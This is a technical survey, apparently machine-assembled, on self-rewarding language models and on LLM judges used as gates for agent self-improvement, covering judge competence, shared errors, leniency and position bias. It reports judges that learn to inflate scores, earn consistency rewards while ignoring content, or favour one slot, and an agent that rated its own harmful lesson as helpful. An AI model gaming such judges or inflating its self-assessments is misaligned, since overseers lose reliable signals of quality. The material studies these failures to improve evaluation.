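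The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.9% after the first round to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The average answer length, by the benchmark's own count, also grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552. Since model judges tend to favour long answers, some of the gain may be due to length. However, the researchers also compared answers to only 50 requests in a blind test and preferred those from the later models more often, so GPT-4's length bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

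The third model won more comparisons than the first but did slightly worse on tests with known answers. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of hard science questions. Yuan and colleagues regard the scores as roughly steady and point out that their prompts had little to do with these skills.

The model also seemed to get better at judging. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the three rounds, although it received no new judging examples after the first. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a less encouraging pattern in the smaller Mistral-7B. A model trained with DPO has two ways of ranking answers: the verdict it gives when asked, and the score implied by how training has shifted its probabilities.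 The two should mostly agree if training has taught the model a stable standard, but they disagreed on about half of all pairs in each of three rounds, about what chance would produce. Zhou and colleagues improved results by training the two rankings to match and using only the pairs on which they agreed.

### Training the judge as well

Self-Rewarding trains the model to write better answers and relies on its judging to improve along with them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that trains the judging directly. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer eleven times, explaining each score in writing. The program picks the answer whose scores vary most, and the model compares the judgments of that answer in pairs, choosing the one that better applies the scoring rules. An Elo fit ranks the judgments, and the best and worst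 become a DPO pair. The loop still ranks answers by their scores and uses pairwise comparison only for judgments.

The researchers also changed how the program picks answers, to keep the answers from getting longer. It picks the shortest of the answers with scores near the top as the preferred one, and the longest of those near the bottom as the rejected one. Average length then barely changed over four rounds. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for the benchmark judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. About 2.6 points of that gain came from the seed data on judging, before the loop began. Self-Rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so training the judge seems to have added about four points.

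The training also made the judge worse in some ways. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. Training on those choices taught it to score generously. After two rounds, its average score for the same set of answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to tell a good answer from a very good one. The model also became more likely to prefer whichever judgment came first. During the first round, the rate rose from 44% to 68% across all comparisons, and from 48% to 88% when the two judgments gave the same score.

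The researchers tried to prevent position bias by asking for every comparison in both orders and giving less weight to wins from the favoured position, but the bias grew anyway. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds and report that position bias hindered further improvement in the third. By the fourth round, when each model picked its best and worst answers to new prompts, GPT-4 agreed with the choice 64.5% of the time for Meta-Rewarding and 64.4% for Self-Rewarding. On this measure, the advantage from training the judge had disappeared. The answers still improved in the last two rounds, so a heavily biased judge can evidently provide a useful training signal for a while.

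### SERL: counting wins and rewarding consistency

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the scores with direct comparisons in *SERL* (self-examining reinforcement learning). Like J-Zero, SERL trains a judge alongside the model that writes the answers. In SERL, one model, Qwen3-8B, fills both roles and needs no seed examples of judging.

For each prompt, the model writes four answers and judges each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order. The program then adds up each answer's wins and uses the win rate as the answer's reward. The mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed counting wins this way for elections in 1951.

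Take one verdict per pair for simplicity, with these results for answers A, B, C and D:

| Pair | Winner | Reward for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 0 |
| A and C | A | +1 |
| A and D | D | −1 |
| B and C | B | +1 |
| B and D | B | +1 |
| C and D | C | 0 |

A and B each win two of their three comparisons, so each gets a reward of 2/3. C and D each win one and get 1/3. The verdicts contain a cycle (A beats B, B beats D and D beats A), but counting wins still gives a usable ranking, though with two ties.

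The last column shows the rewards SERL uses to train the model's judging. A verdict earns +1 if its winner ranks above its loser in the overall count, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if the two are tied. The verdict for D over A therefore counts as an error because A won more comparisons overall, even though that verdict might have been the only correct one of the six.

SERL then applies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need preferred and rejected pairs. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. In the example, A and B get +1 and C and D get −1, so training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. The same calculation gives +0.9 to each of the three consistent verdicts and −1.8 to the lone dissenting verdict, for D. Ou and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting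 model.

To counter known biases, a win counts only if the two answers' lengths are within about 20% of each other, and it counts for more if the shorter answer wins. Without this rule, summaries grew from around 600 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 1,000 within a few rounds of training.

The second safeguard is swapping the order of the answers in half of the comparisons, which the consistency reward makes essential. Suppose the program always showed the pairs in the same order and the judge always picked the second answer. D would beat everyone, C would beat A and B, and B would beat A. This ranking is perfectly consistent, so every verdict would earn +1 even though the judge had ignored what the answers said. With the swap, the same habit gives every answer the same number of wins and earns no reward. When Ou and colleagues removed the swap, the judge developed a preference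 for the second position.

Swapping does not correct a bias that depends on the answers themselves. A judge that always chose the more confident answer would also produce a consistent ranking and receive the full reward. During training, the average reward for judging rose from 0.45 to 0.6, which Ou and colleagues describe as 80% accuracy. This reward measures how often the model's verdicts agree with each other. SERL uses no outside evidence of whether those verdicts are right, whereas Kimi K2's critic also learns from tasks with checkable answers.

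SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.37% to 59.90% without making its answers longer. That is not far below the 62.16% of Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size. Without the reward for judging, the win rate reached only 54.50%, so more than two-thirds of the gain depended on training the judge. With only the reward for judging, the win rate fell slightly, to 51.47%. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-1.7B, which went from 31.61% to 34.40%.

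Ou and colleagues also reran the two earlier methods on Qwen3-8B without seed data. Self-Rewarding stayed between 50.0% and 51.3% over three rounds, below the untrained model. Meta-Rewarding reached 54.7% after one round, then fell to 52.5% by the fourth. These runs used settings that the original teams recommended for other models, so better tuning might have helped. Still, the results suggest that the earlier gains relied partly on human examples and on starting from weaker models.

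GPT-4 judges the answers in AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged the other tests of SERL, on summaries and stories. All of the evidence therefore shows that another language model rated the new answers higher. If Qwen's judgments and GPT-4's both favour a certain style, training towards that style would raise the win rate even if readers gained nothing. Ou and colleagues checked that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave similar verdicts, but two models from the same company are likely to share biases.

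One comparison in the SERL paper shows how hard it is to find a better measure of quality. It tests SERL against a version of the model trained with an outside reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording overlaps with that of one written by a person. GPT-4o preferred SERL's summary in 295 of 300 cases and called the other five ties. Word overlap is a crude reward, and the human summaries in this dataset are of uneven quality. But SERL's summaries were also nearly five times as long, so the result doesn't show whether they were better or GPT-4o simply favors more detail.

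### Scores, pairs or triples

SERL differs from its predecessors in several ways, so its results can't show how much comparison itself contributes. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) varied only the form of judging. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 chat prompts, with eight answers to each, and used the same model as a prompted judge. It judged answers one at a time (pointwise), in pairs (pairwise) or in threes (listwise). It scored each answer numerically in every case, so "pairwise" here means that the judge saw two answers together before scoring both.

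The all-pairs version compares all 28 pairs of the eight answers, showing each pair in both orders. A lighter version picks one answer at random as a pivot and compares the other seven only with it. Aggarwal and colleagues tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard 2.0, which has separate sets for hard prompts and creative writing. Language models judged the answers, and the figures are win rates in percent.

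| How the judge saw the answers | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One at a time | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with one pivot | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Triples | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs of answers beat scoring each answer separately on every measure. Comparing triples did best on the hard prompts, where the margin of error is about one point, but did slightly worse than comparing all pairs on the other prompts. The number of triples grows with the cube of the number of answers, so triples are hard to justify for everyday chat.

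Part of the advantage may come from the number of judgments. In the all-pairs version, each answer's reward is the average of 14 scores, while an answer judged separately gets only one. Averaging reduces random error in either format. The pivot version uses far fewer judgments, and its advantage over separate scores is small and inconsistent. Aggarwal and colleagues did not run the fairer test, in which the judge would score each answer separately 14 times. Their results support making more comparisons, but they don't show that one comparison is much more useful than one score.

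They also test self-judging against answer keys, which the chat experiments do not. The same small model trained on 3,000 hard mathematics problems without seeing the solutions, using its own separate scores as the reward. Its average on five sets of competition problems rose from 35.2% to 38.8%. Because those problems have known answers, the gain can't come from pleasing a judge. Using a 32-billion-parameter judge that had first learned from labelled examples raised the average to 43.4%, which suggests that the quality of the judge limits how far such training can go. The same preparation didn't help the small judge, and the model trained with it scored 37.8%.

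### What "Why Self-Rewarding Works" proves

It may seem odd that a model can improve by learning from itself, since no new information comes in. One explanation is that it already produces good answers some of the time, and training makes them more frequent. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer the first mathematical guarantees for this kind of loop, but they study a simplified version of it. Their model never gives a verdict. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model itself assigns to it,

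r(x, y) = log π(y|x)

so the model learns to favour whatever it already considers likely.

Fu and colleagues' key quantity, κ, measures how unsure the model is. It is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer to a prompt. For example, κ is 2 if p is always 50%, and 100 if p is always 1%. They first show that a single round of training can fail when κ is large compared with the number n of training pairs. On some hard problems, the chance that the model still gives its top answer a probability of one half or less after that round is at least roughly √(κ₀/n), where κ₀ is the starting value of κ.

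For T rounds, they prove an upper limit on the chance that the model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, for any chosen δ between 0 and 1. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is

1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest lead of that answer over the runner-up, on a log scale. The limit falls as 1/√n, so using four times as many pairs halves it. The second term in the brackets reflects the influence of the starting model and shrinks quickly with more rounds. With 10,000 pairs per round and c at 1%, each extra round divides this term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds can make up for a poor starting model.

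The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero in every round, that the training constant β is no larger than about 1/√n, and that the kind of model in use can represent the ideal solution. Fu and colleagues also work out the case of a linear softmax model, which is much simpler than a real language model, and leave full transformers as an open problem.

The assumption about c weakens the conclusion about poor starting models. Because c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, κ₀ is at most 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, even after one round, so all further rounds together can at most halve the limit. A very unsure starting model has a large κ₀, but it also makes c small, which keeps the first term large no matter how many rounds follow.

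The theorem also concerns the model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds do not aim to match any true preference outside the model. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 35% of the time. Training on its own log-probabilities will push the probability of the right answer towards 100%. If the two figures are swapped, the same training will make the model confidently wrong on a question it used to get right 35% of the time.

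## How much a comparator can know

A model that trains on its own judgments becomes more confident in its existing answers, whether or not they are correct. A comparator used as a gate has a similar limit. Without an answer key, it needs another standard, and for many questions the only one available is its own ability to answer them. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula that a builder can check before letting a comparator control a loop.

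### The judge as a solver

Chen and colleagues assume that the judge works out its own answer to each question and checks whether the candidate's answer matches. Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them right. The judge finds the right answer with probability c, its competence. Otherwise, it is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong answers. It scores the candidate 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

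They measure the quality of these scores by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5. A right answer matches the judge's own with probability c, and a wrong one does so with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1), which gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

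If a judge that solves 60% of four-option multiple-choice questions is shown one right and one wrong answer, its own answer matches the right one 60% of the time and the wrong one about 13% of the time. In the other 27% of cases it matches neither, so the judge guesses and is right half the time. In total, it picks the right answer about 73% of the time, which agrees with the formula.

A judge that can only guess among k possible answers has a competence of 1/k and an AUC of 0.5. It has to do better than guessing at the task itself before its scores carry any information about which answers are right. In free text, the number of possible answers is practically unlimited and two wrong answers rarely coincide, so the AUC becomes (1 + c)/2, where c is the judge's competence. A judge with a competence of 0.6 would then reach an AUC of 0.80.

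*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an experiment that made the hidden solving step explicit by requiring the judge to write its own program before scoring any others. On one task, the judge's program passed all three held-out checks, and every run of the loop ended with fully correct candidates. On another, the program had to read descriptions of durations and reject malformed ones. The judge's program accepted some malformed input and scored 0.667 on the checks. The candidates settled at exactly 0.667 in one run but reached 0.958 in the other, so the judge's own score doesn't strictly limit theirs.

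### Mistakes in common

The 13% in the example assumes that the judge's wrong answers are scattered evenly over the options. Models that learned from similar data may instead fall for the same wrong option. Chen and colleagues write ρ for the chance that the judge's own answer matches the candidate's when the candidate is wrong, and the formula becomes

AUC = (1 + c − ρ) / 2

With c still at 0.6, raising ρ from 0.13 to 0.4 lowers the AUC from 0.73 to 0.60. At a ρ of 0.6 the AUC is 0.5, so the scores are worthless even though the judge solves most of the questions. A judge that always reached the same answer as the agent would approve everything the agent wrote. A judge therefore has to beat the guessing rate to be useful, but that isn't enough.

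Models share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 wrong verdicts on health questions from a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Three language models repeated those wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. This result measures agreement between judges, not between a judge and the agent it assesses. It also means that a panel of different models corrects fewer errors than its size suggests.

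### When checking is easier than solving

For some tasks, a judge can spot a bad answer without being able to produce a good one. It can notice that a physics result has the wrong units, or that a step in a proof doesn't follow. A scoring guide or source document also gives it a standard that doesn't depend on its own solution. Chen and colleagues exclude these cases and apply their model only to questions with a single right answer, judged without a guide or outside evidence.

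Whether a judge helps can depend on what information it has. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge reports faults in an agent's answers, and the agent then revises the answers. On a test of following instructions, the answers met 84% of the constraints before revision. This rose to 88% after revision when the judge had seen the instructions, but fell to 70% when it hadn't. Telling the agent to revise without a report gave 87%, so seeing the instructions mainly kept the judge from making the answers worse.

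### Measuring the judge before it has any power

Chen and colleagues tested their formula with SkillOpt, a program that improves an agent by rewriting its skill, a document of instructions for one kind of task. SkillOpt decides whether to accept a rewrite by checking the agent's answers against an answer key. Claude Sonnet also scored the answers during these runs, but its scores did not affect any decisions. If they had, the search would have begun to favour answers that Sonnet overrated, and the measurement would have been based on a distorted set of answers.

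Sonnet scored answers one at a time, so to get closer to a comparison, the researchers paired right and wrong answers to the same question. When pairs mix different questions, a judge can get a good AUC without reading the answers, by giving higher scores on easy questions, which the agent gets right more often. Restricting pairs to the same question lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.855 to 0.735.

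Claude Haiku was both the agent and a second judge. "Solved alone" is the share of questions the judge answered correctly by itself, and the next column is the highest AUC the formula allows for that share.

| Questions | Judge | Solved alone | Highest AUC predicted | AUC measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
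| Factual, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA science, four options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735* |
| GPQA science, four options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794* |

\* Pairs answers to different questions, so probably too high.

Sonnet barely beat the 20% guessing rate on research mathematics, and its scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An agent would learn nothing from such a judge, however many verdicts it collected. Only the GPQA result exceeded the predicted limit. Each GPQA question had only one answer to score, so the researchers couldn't make the fairer pairing. Haiku may also solve more questions when it can read someone else's working.

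The two judges' results on factual questions hint that a judge can share the mistakes of the model it judges. Haiku answered more of the questions correctly than Sonnet, yet it was worse than Sonnet at judging Haiku's own answers. Under the formula with ρ, Haiku's result implies it agreed with 37% of the wrong answers, against 10% for Sonnet. Noisier scores could produce the same gap, so this is only a hint, but it is a reason to be wary of choosing a judge only by how accurately it answers the questions itself.

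Four judges from other model families showed the same broad pattern. On mathematics, they solved 8% to 21% of the questions and had AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they solved 33% to 80% and had AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. Within a task, though, judges that solved more questions did not reliably have higher AUCs. Qwen-7B solved the fewest factual questions but had the second-highest AUC on them. The AUCs also come from comparing answers to different questions, which adds the kind of noise the researchers had tried to remove.

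A published benchmark score is a poor substitute for measuring competence directly. Sonnet correctly answered 84% of the GPQA questions it finished within its word limit. Its score fell to 62.6% when unfinished questions were counted as wrong, and it scored 54.7% on a newer set of similar questions. The formula gives an AUC of 0.89 for 84% and 0.70 for 54.7%, a difference that could determine whether the judge is used.

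### Giving the judge control

Chen and colleagues then used judges to decide which rewrites to accept, in a small pilot with three random seeds on factual questions and two on mathematics. A judge passed their screen if its within-question AUC was above 0.5 by more than sampling error. They compared the judges with a gate that used the answer key and one that accepted or rejected rewrites at random.

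| Questions | Gate | Final score | Harmful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
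| Mathematics | Random | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The failing judge on mathematics did worse than the random gate in both of its runs. Its AUC in this experiment was 0.425, so it tended to prefer wrong answers, and selecting on those preferences made the agent worse.

The judge that passed the screen accepted no harmful changes, though with so few runs this doesn't show that it never would. It also had the lowest average score on factual questions of the four gates, including the random one. The runs overlap, with scores from 0.800 to 0.850 for the judge and from 0.825 to 0.925 for the random gate, so the order could easily be luck. The screen may predict which mistakes a judge will make, but this pilot gives no sign that passing it leads to a better agent.

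These judges gave scores too, so the pilot doesn't show how a direct comparator would have done. Seeing both answers may help a model notice a difference that its scores don't reflect, as Landesberg found, but it can't help much if the model has no idea which answer is right.

### How accurate a gate has to be

A judge that beats chance by a wide margin can still fail to improve an agent if most of the proposed changes are harmful. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 30 help and 70 hurt, each by the same amount. A judge that is right 70% of the time accepts 21 of the helpful changes and 21 of the harmful ones, so the gains and losses cancel. The agent is no better than when it started, though it is much better than if it had accepted every change.

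More generally, let p be the share of proposals that help, g their average gain and h the average loss from the rest. If the gate accepts a helpful change with probability a and a harmful one with probability b, the expected change per proposal is

p · a · g − (1 − p) · b · h

The loop makes progress on average only if

a / b > (1 − p)h / (p · g)

If harmful changes did twice as much damage as helpful ones did good, the gate in the example would need about 82% accuracy to break even.

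The condition is simpler when gains and losses are the same size, g, and the gate has the same accuracy, q, on helpful and harmful changes. The expected change per proposal is then (p + q − 1)g, which is positive only if q is greater than 1 − p, the share of proposals that are harmful. If only one proposal in ten helps, the gate needs an accuracy above 90%.

Helpful changes probably become rarer as an agent improves, because it makes the easy ones early. With a gate that is 70% accurate, the agent improves if half of the proposals help, stays level if 30% do, and gets worse if 20% do. Such a loop would tend to stall when the share of helpful proposals falls to the gate's error rate, even if much better versions of the agent were possible.

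Combining several verdicts can move that point. If the verdicts' errors are independent, a majority of three is 78% accurate, and the agent in the example would gain the equivalent of about eight helpful changes per 100 proposals. This estimate applies only if each accepted child replaces its parent. A loop that keeps a pool of candidates can recover from accepting a bad child if a later evaluation ranks that child low.

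Some judges are far less accurate than an agent might need to decide which changes to keep. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell an agent's successful runs from its failed ones. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on successes and on failures. One agent judge scored 56.8%, then 63.4% after its developers used labelled mistakes to revise its instructions. If the improved judge were equally accurate on helpful and harmful changes and judged each change once, more than about 37% of proposed changes would have to be helpful for most of the accepted ones to be helpful.

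Judges can do much better when the candidates differ more. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a judge scored finished skills by reading them, without seeing any test results. The order of its scores matched the order of test performance in 108 of 126 pairs, or 85.7%. A gate that accurate would need only about 15% of proposals to be helpful. But the same skills appear in several pairs, so this is weaker evidence than 126 independent pairs would provide. Two finished skills also probably differ more than a parent and a lightly edited child.

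### Errors in one direction

Two gates with the same balanced accuracy can have opposite effects on an agent. A lenient gate might accept 95% of helpful changes and 45% of harmful ones, while a strict gate accepts 55% and 5%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%. With 30 helpful and 70 harmful proposals, the lenient gate accepts slightly more harmful changes than helpful ones, and the agent gets worse. The strict gate accepts about 17 helpful changes and three or four harmful ones.

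Leniency does similar damage when an agent has to discard parts of itself. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes short skills for itself, keeps up to 50 in use and retires those that don't work. Once a skill has been used at least 100 times, the program retires it if its success rate is 45% or less. Success was determined by running tests. On held-out programming problems, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from about 26% to 58% over 100 rounds, while a version without skills stayed flat.

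The whole improvement disappeared when the rule for retiring skills was too strict. Under that rule, the program retired a skill after as few as 20 uses unless its successes outnumbered its failures. Some useful skills will fail more often than they succeed over a short stretch, so the program discards them too.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, on average, the agent can't fall more than a fixed distance below its performance without skills. With their settings, that distance is 35 percentage points. Since the agent started at 26%, the guarantee ruled nothing out in their main experiment. The proof assumes that the recorded figure is an unbiased estimate of how much a skill helps compared with having no skill, but the figure measures only how often the agent succeeds with the skill. A skill that raised success from 26% to 40% would score −0.20, and the program would retire it for failing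 too often.

Bias is a more serious problem when the judge is a model. *The Blind Curator* (2026), by the same researchers, studied this by adding errors to a reward known to be accurate. Retirement still worked when the errors were random and went in both directions. When the errors recorded failures as passes, retirement stopped once they became common enough, and collecting more data did not restore it.

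The rule from *Ratchet* shows why. Suppose a skill succeeds 30% of the time, so the program should retire it. If the judge mislabels 30% of successes and 30% of failures, the recorded success rate is 42%, and the program still retires the skill. If the judge records every success correctly but also records 30% of failures as successes, the recorded rate is 51%, and the program keeps the skill. The second judge makes fewer mistakes overall, but all of them raise the recorded rate. More uses of the skill would only narrow the estimate around 51%.

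The damage may not show up in the agent's overall results. Zhang and colleagues found that quality fell only where the false passes also left the agent with too few recorded failures from which to write new skills. Elsewhere, quality held steady even though the bad skills remained. *Beyond Gain* (2026), which studies other retirement rules, also shows that an overall score can miss differences in which skills an agent keeps. Two of its rules retired 18 and 31 skills, with only ten in common, but a benchmark of 81 tasks showed no detectable difference between the resulting agents. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19 points, so the benchmark could detect a large loss.

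Judges can also be lenient when nobody has added errors. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests explanations of why a system denied a request. Three judges, including GPT-6 Luna, rated the reasons in 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct. Those ratings barely separated explanations that would help someone get the request approved from those that wouldn't, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62. When the judges were asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna's AUC was 0.97 and the weakest judge's was 0.67. Judges can evidently use information to answer a specific question about the outcome that they don't use when asked generally about correctness.

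*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that judged its own lessons too leniently. The agent wrote lessons for itself and tagged them as helpful or harmful after each task. One lesson told it always to finish with a concrete answer, although many tasks called for no answer. On those tasks, the agent wrongly gave an answer 69% of the time with that lesson and related ones in its prompt, and 37.5% of the time without these lessons. It had tagged the lesson as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The agent saw only runs that included the lesson, so it could not compare them with runs that left it out.

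A pairwise gate compares outputs from before and after the change. General leniency matters less in this setup because it benefits parent and child alike, and the comparator still has to choose between them. One-sided errors are more likely to come from a bias toward features that revisions tend to add, such as length or a confident tone. Like leniency, this bias would raise the acceptance rate for harmful changes as well as helpful ones.

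Zhang and colleagues recommend planting known defects in outputs before deployment and counting how many the judge passes. A builder could adapt this to a comparator by pairing good outputs with deliberately damaged copies and counting how often the damaged copy wins. This estimates b only for the kinds of damage the builder included.

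## When the order of presentation decides

A comparator reads one candidate before the other, and the order alone can change its verdict. Position bias is the tendency to favour the candidate in one slot, first or second, regardless of quality. A builder can measure it without knowing which candidate is better, because the verdict should stay the same when the order is swapped.

To test whether order affects the verdict, the comparator judges each pair twice, reading the parent's output first in one call and the child's first in the other. It should pick the same output both times, or call a tie both times if ties are allowed. The swap error is the share of pairs on which it fails to do so, for example by picking the second output in both calls. A high swap error doesn't prove bias, since a comparator that chose at random would fail on half of all pairs. But random failures favor each position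 equally often, while biased ones mostly favor the same position.

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that model judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), they proposed calling the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and recording a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

### How often verdicts fail to swap

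In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Picking one of the three possible verdicts at random would give inconsistent results on 67% of pairs, so Llama3-8B was less consistent than chance.

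Newer and larger models still have the problem. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of chatbot replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The average swap error was 31.4%, and the lowest was 24.4%. These pairs are a reasonable proxy for the outputs of a parent agent and its lightly edited child, since nearly all of the text is the same.

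Judges differ widely in how strongly presentation order biases them. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated this bias for three judges of news summaries, using a coefficient β that is 0 when there is no bias and negative when the judge favours the second summary. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the paper's model, the odds of choosing the first of two equally good summaries are exp(2β), so when the three judges don't call a tie, they would choose the second about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively. When each pair was shown in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on one pair.

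### Where on the quality scale the bias falls

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) examines which pairs cause these failures. The study used 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 tenth-grade essays that people had marked from one to six. Six small judge models compared the texts in both orders. The table gives the results for the reading passages. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gap in human ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

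| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, close pairs | Same verdict in both orders, far pairs | Correlation with the teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Every judge was much more consistent when the two answers were far apart in quality. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in thirteen other judges, whose swap error rates ranged from 7% to 28% when the answers came from models of very different ability, and from 25% to 57% when one model had written all the answers.

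The direction of the bias also changed with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini's two verdicts disagreed, it favoured the first slot 97% of the time for reading passages and 3% of the time for essays. Both Ministral models showed the same reversal. A builder who measures the bias on one task therefore can't assume it will be the same on another.

Brocai and Becker argue that failures on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two texts' scores differ by 0.1, the better one should win about 52% of the time, so a reversed verdict is hardly a mistake. If they differ by 3, the better one should win 95% of the time, and a reversed verdict is strong evidence that the judge has misread the pair. Across the twelve combinations of judge and text collection, how well a judge's ranking matched the human one correlated strongly with its consistency on far pairs (0.90) but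 only weakly with its consistency on close pairs (0.25). Twelve is a small sample, but Gemma-3-4B is a persuasive example because it was very inconsistent on close pairs yet ranked the passages about as well as GPT-5.4-nano did.

The same indecision explains most apparent contradictions between verdicts. Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie when the two orders disagreed, then examined groups of three texts. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, made up 0.0% of the groups for every judge. The usual contradiction was that a judge tied A with B and B with C but still preferred A to C. That is reasonable if the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each too small to see, but the combined gap is not. Judges with more swap errors also tended to have more contradictions (a correlation of 0.93).

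A loop that compares each pair in only one order can produce a cycle of preferences from position bias alone. Suppose a comparator can't tell three candidates apart and always picks the second one shown. If it is shown A then B, B then C, and C then A, then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

The reassurance about rankings doesn't apply to a gate either. In a ranking, pairs that differ widely in quality settle the broad order, and many errors on close pairs cancel out. A gate compares a child with its parent, which is usually a close pair, and acts on a handful of verdicts. Where an edit turns a wrong answer into a right one, the comparator will probably give the same verdict in either order, but on the other questions the verdict may depend on which answer is shown first.

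### What the bias does to a gate

Suppose a comparator picks the second output 90% of the time when it detects no difference in quality, and a gate follows the majority of three verdicts. If the gate always shows the child second, it accepts a worthless change with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%, compared with about 3% if it always shows the child first. Voting makes the bias worse because all three verdicts lean the same way. With a single verdict, the gate would accept the change 90% of the time with the child second and 10% with the child first.

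The next table extends the example to children that are better or worse than the parent by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap that an unbiased comparator would judge correctly 73% of the time. The calculation assumes that the slot shifts the log-odds of every verdict by the same amount and that verdicts are otherwise independent. In the two rows that use both orders, a question counts for a version only if that version wins it in both orders.

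| How the gate shows the outputs | Model calls | Worse children accepted | Equal children accepted | Better children accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child always second | 3 | 86% | 97% | over 99% |
| Child always first | 3 | under 1% | 3% | 14% |
| Random order for each question | 3 | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| Both orders, child must win more questions | 6 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Both orders, an equal count accepts the child | 6 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
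| Comparator without position bias | 3 | 18% | 50% | 82% |

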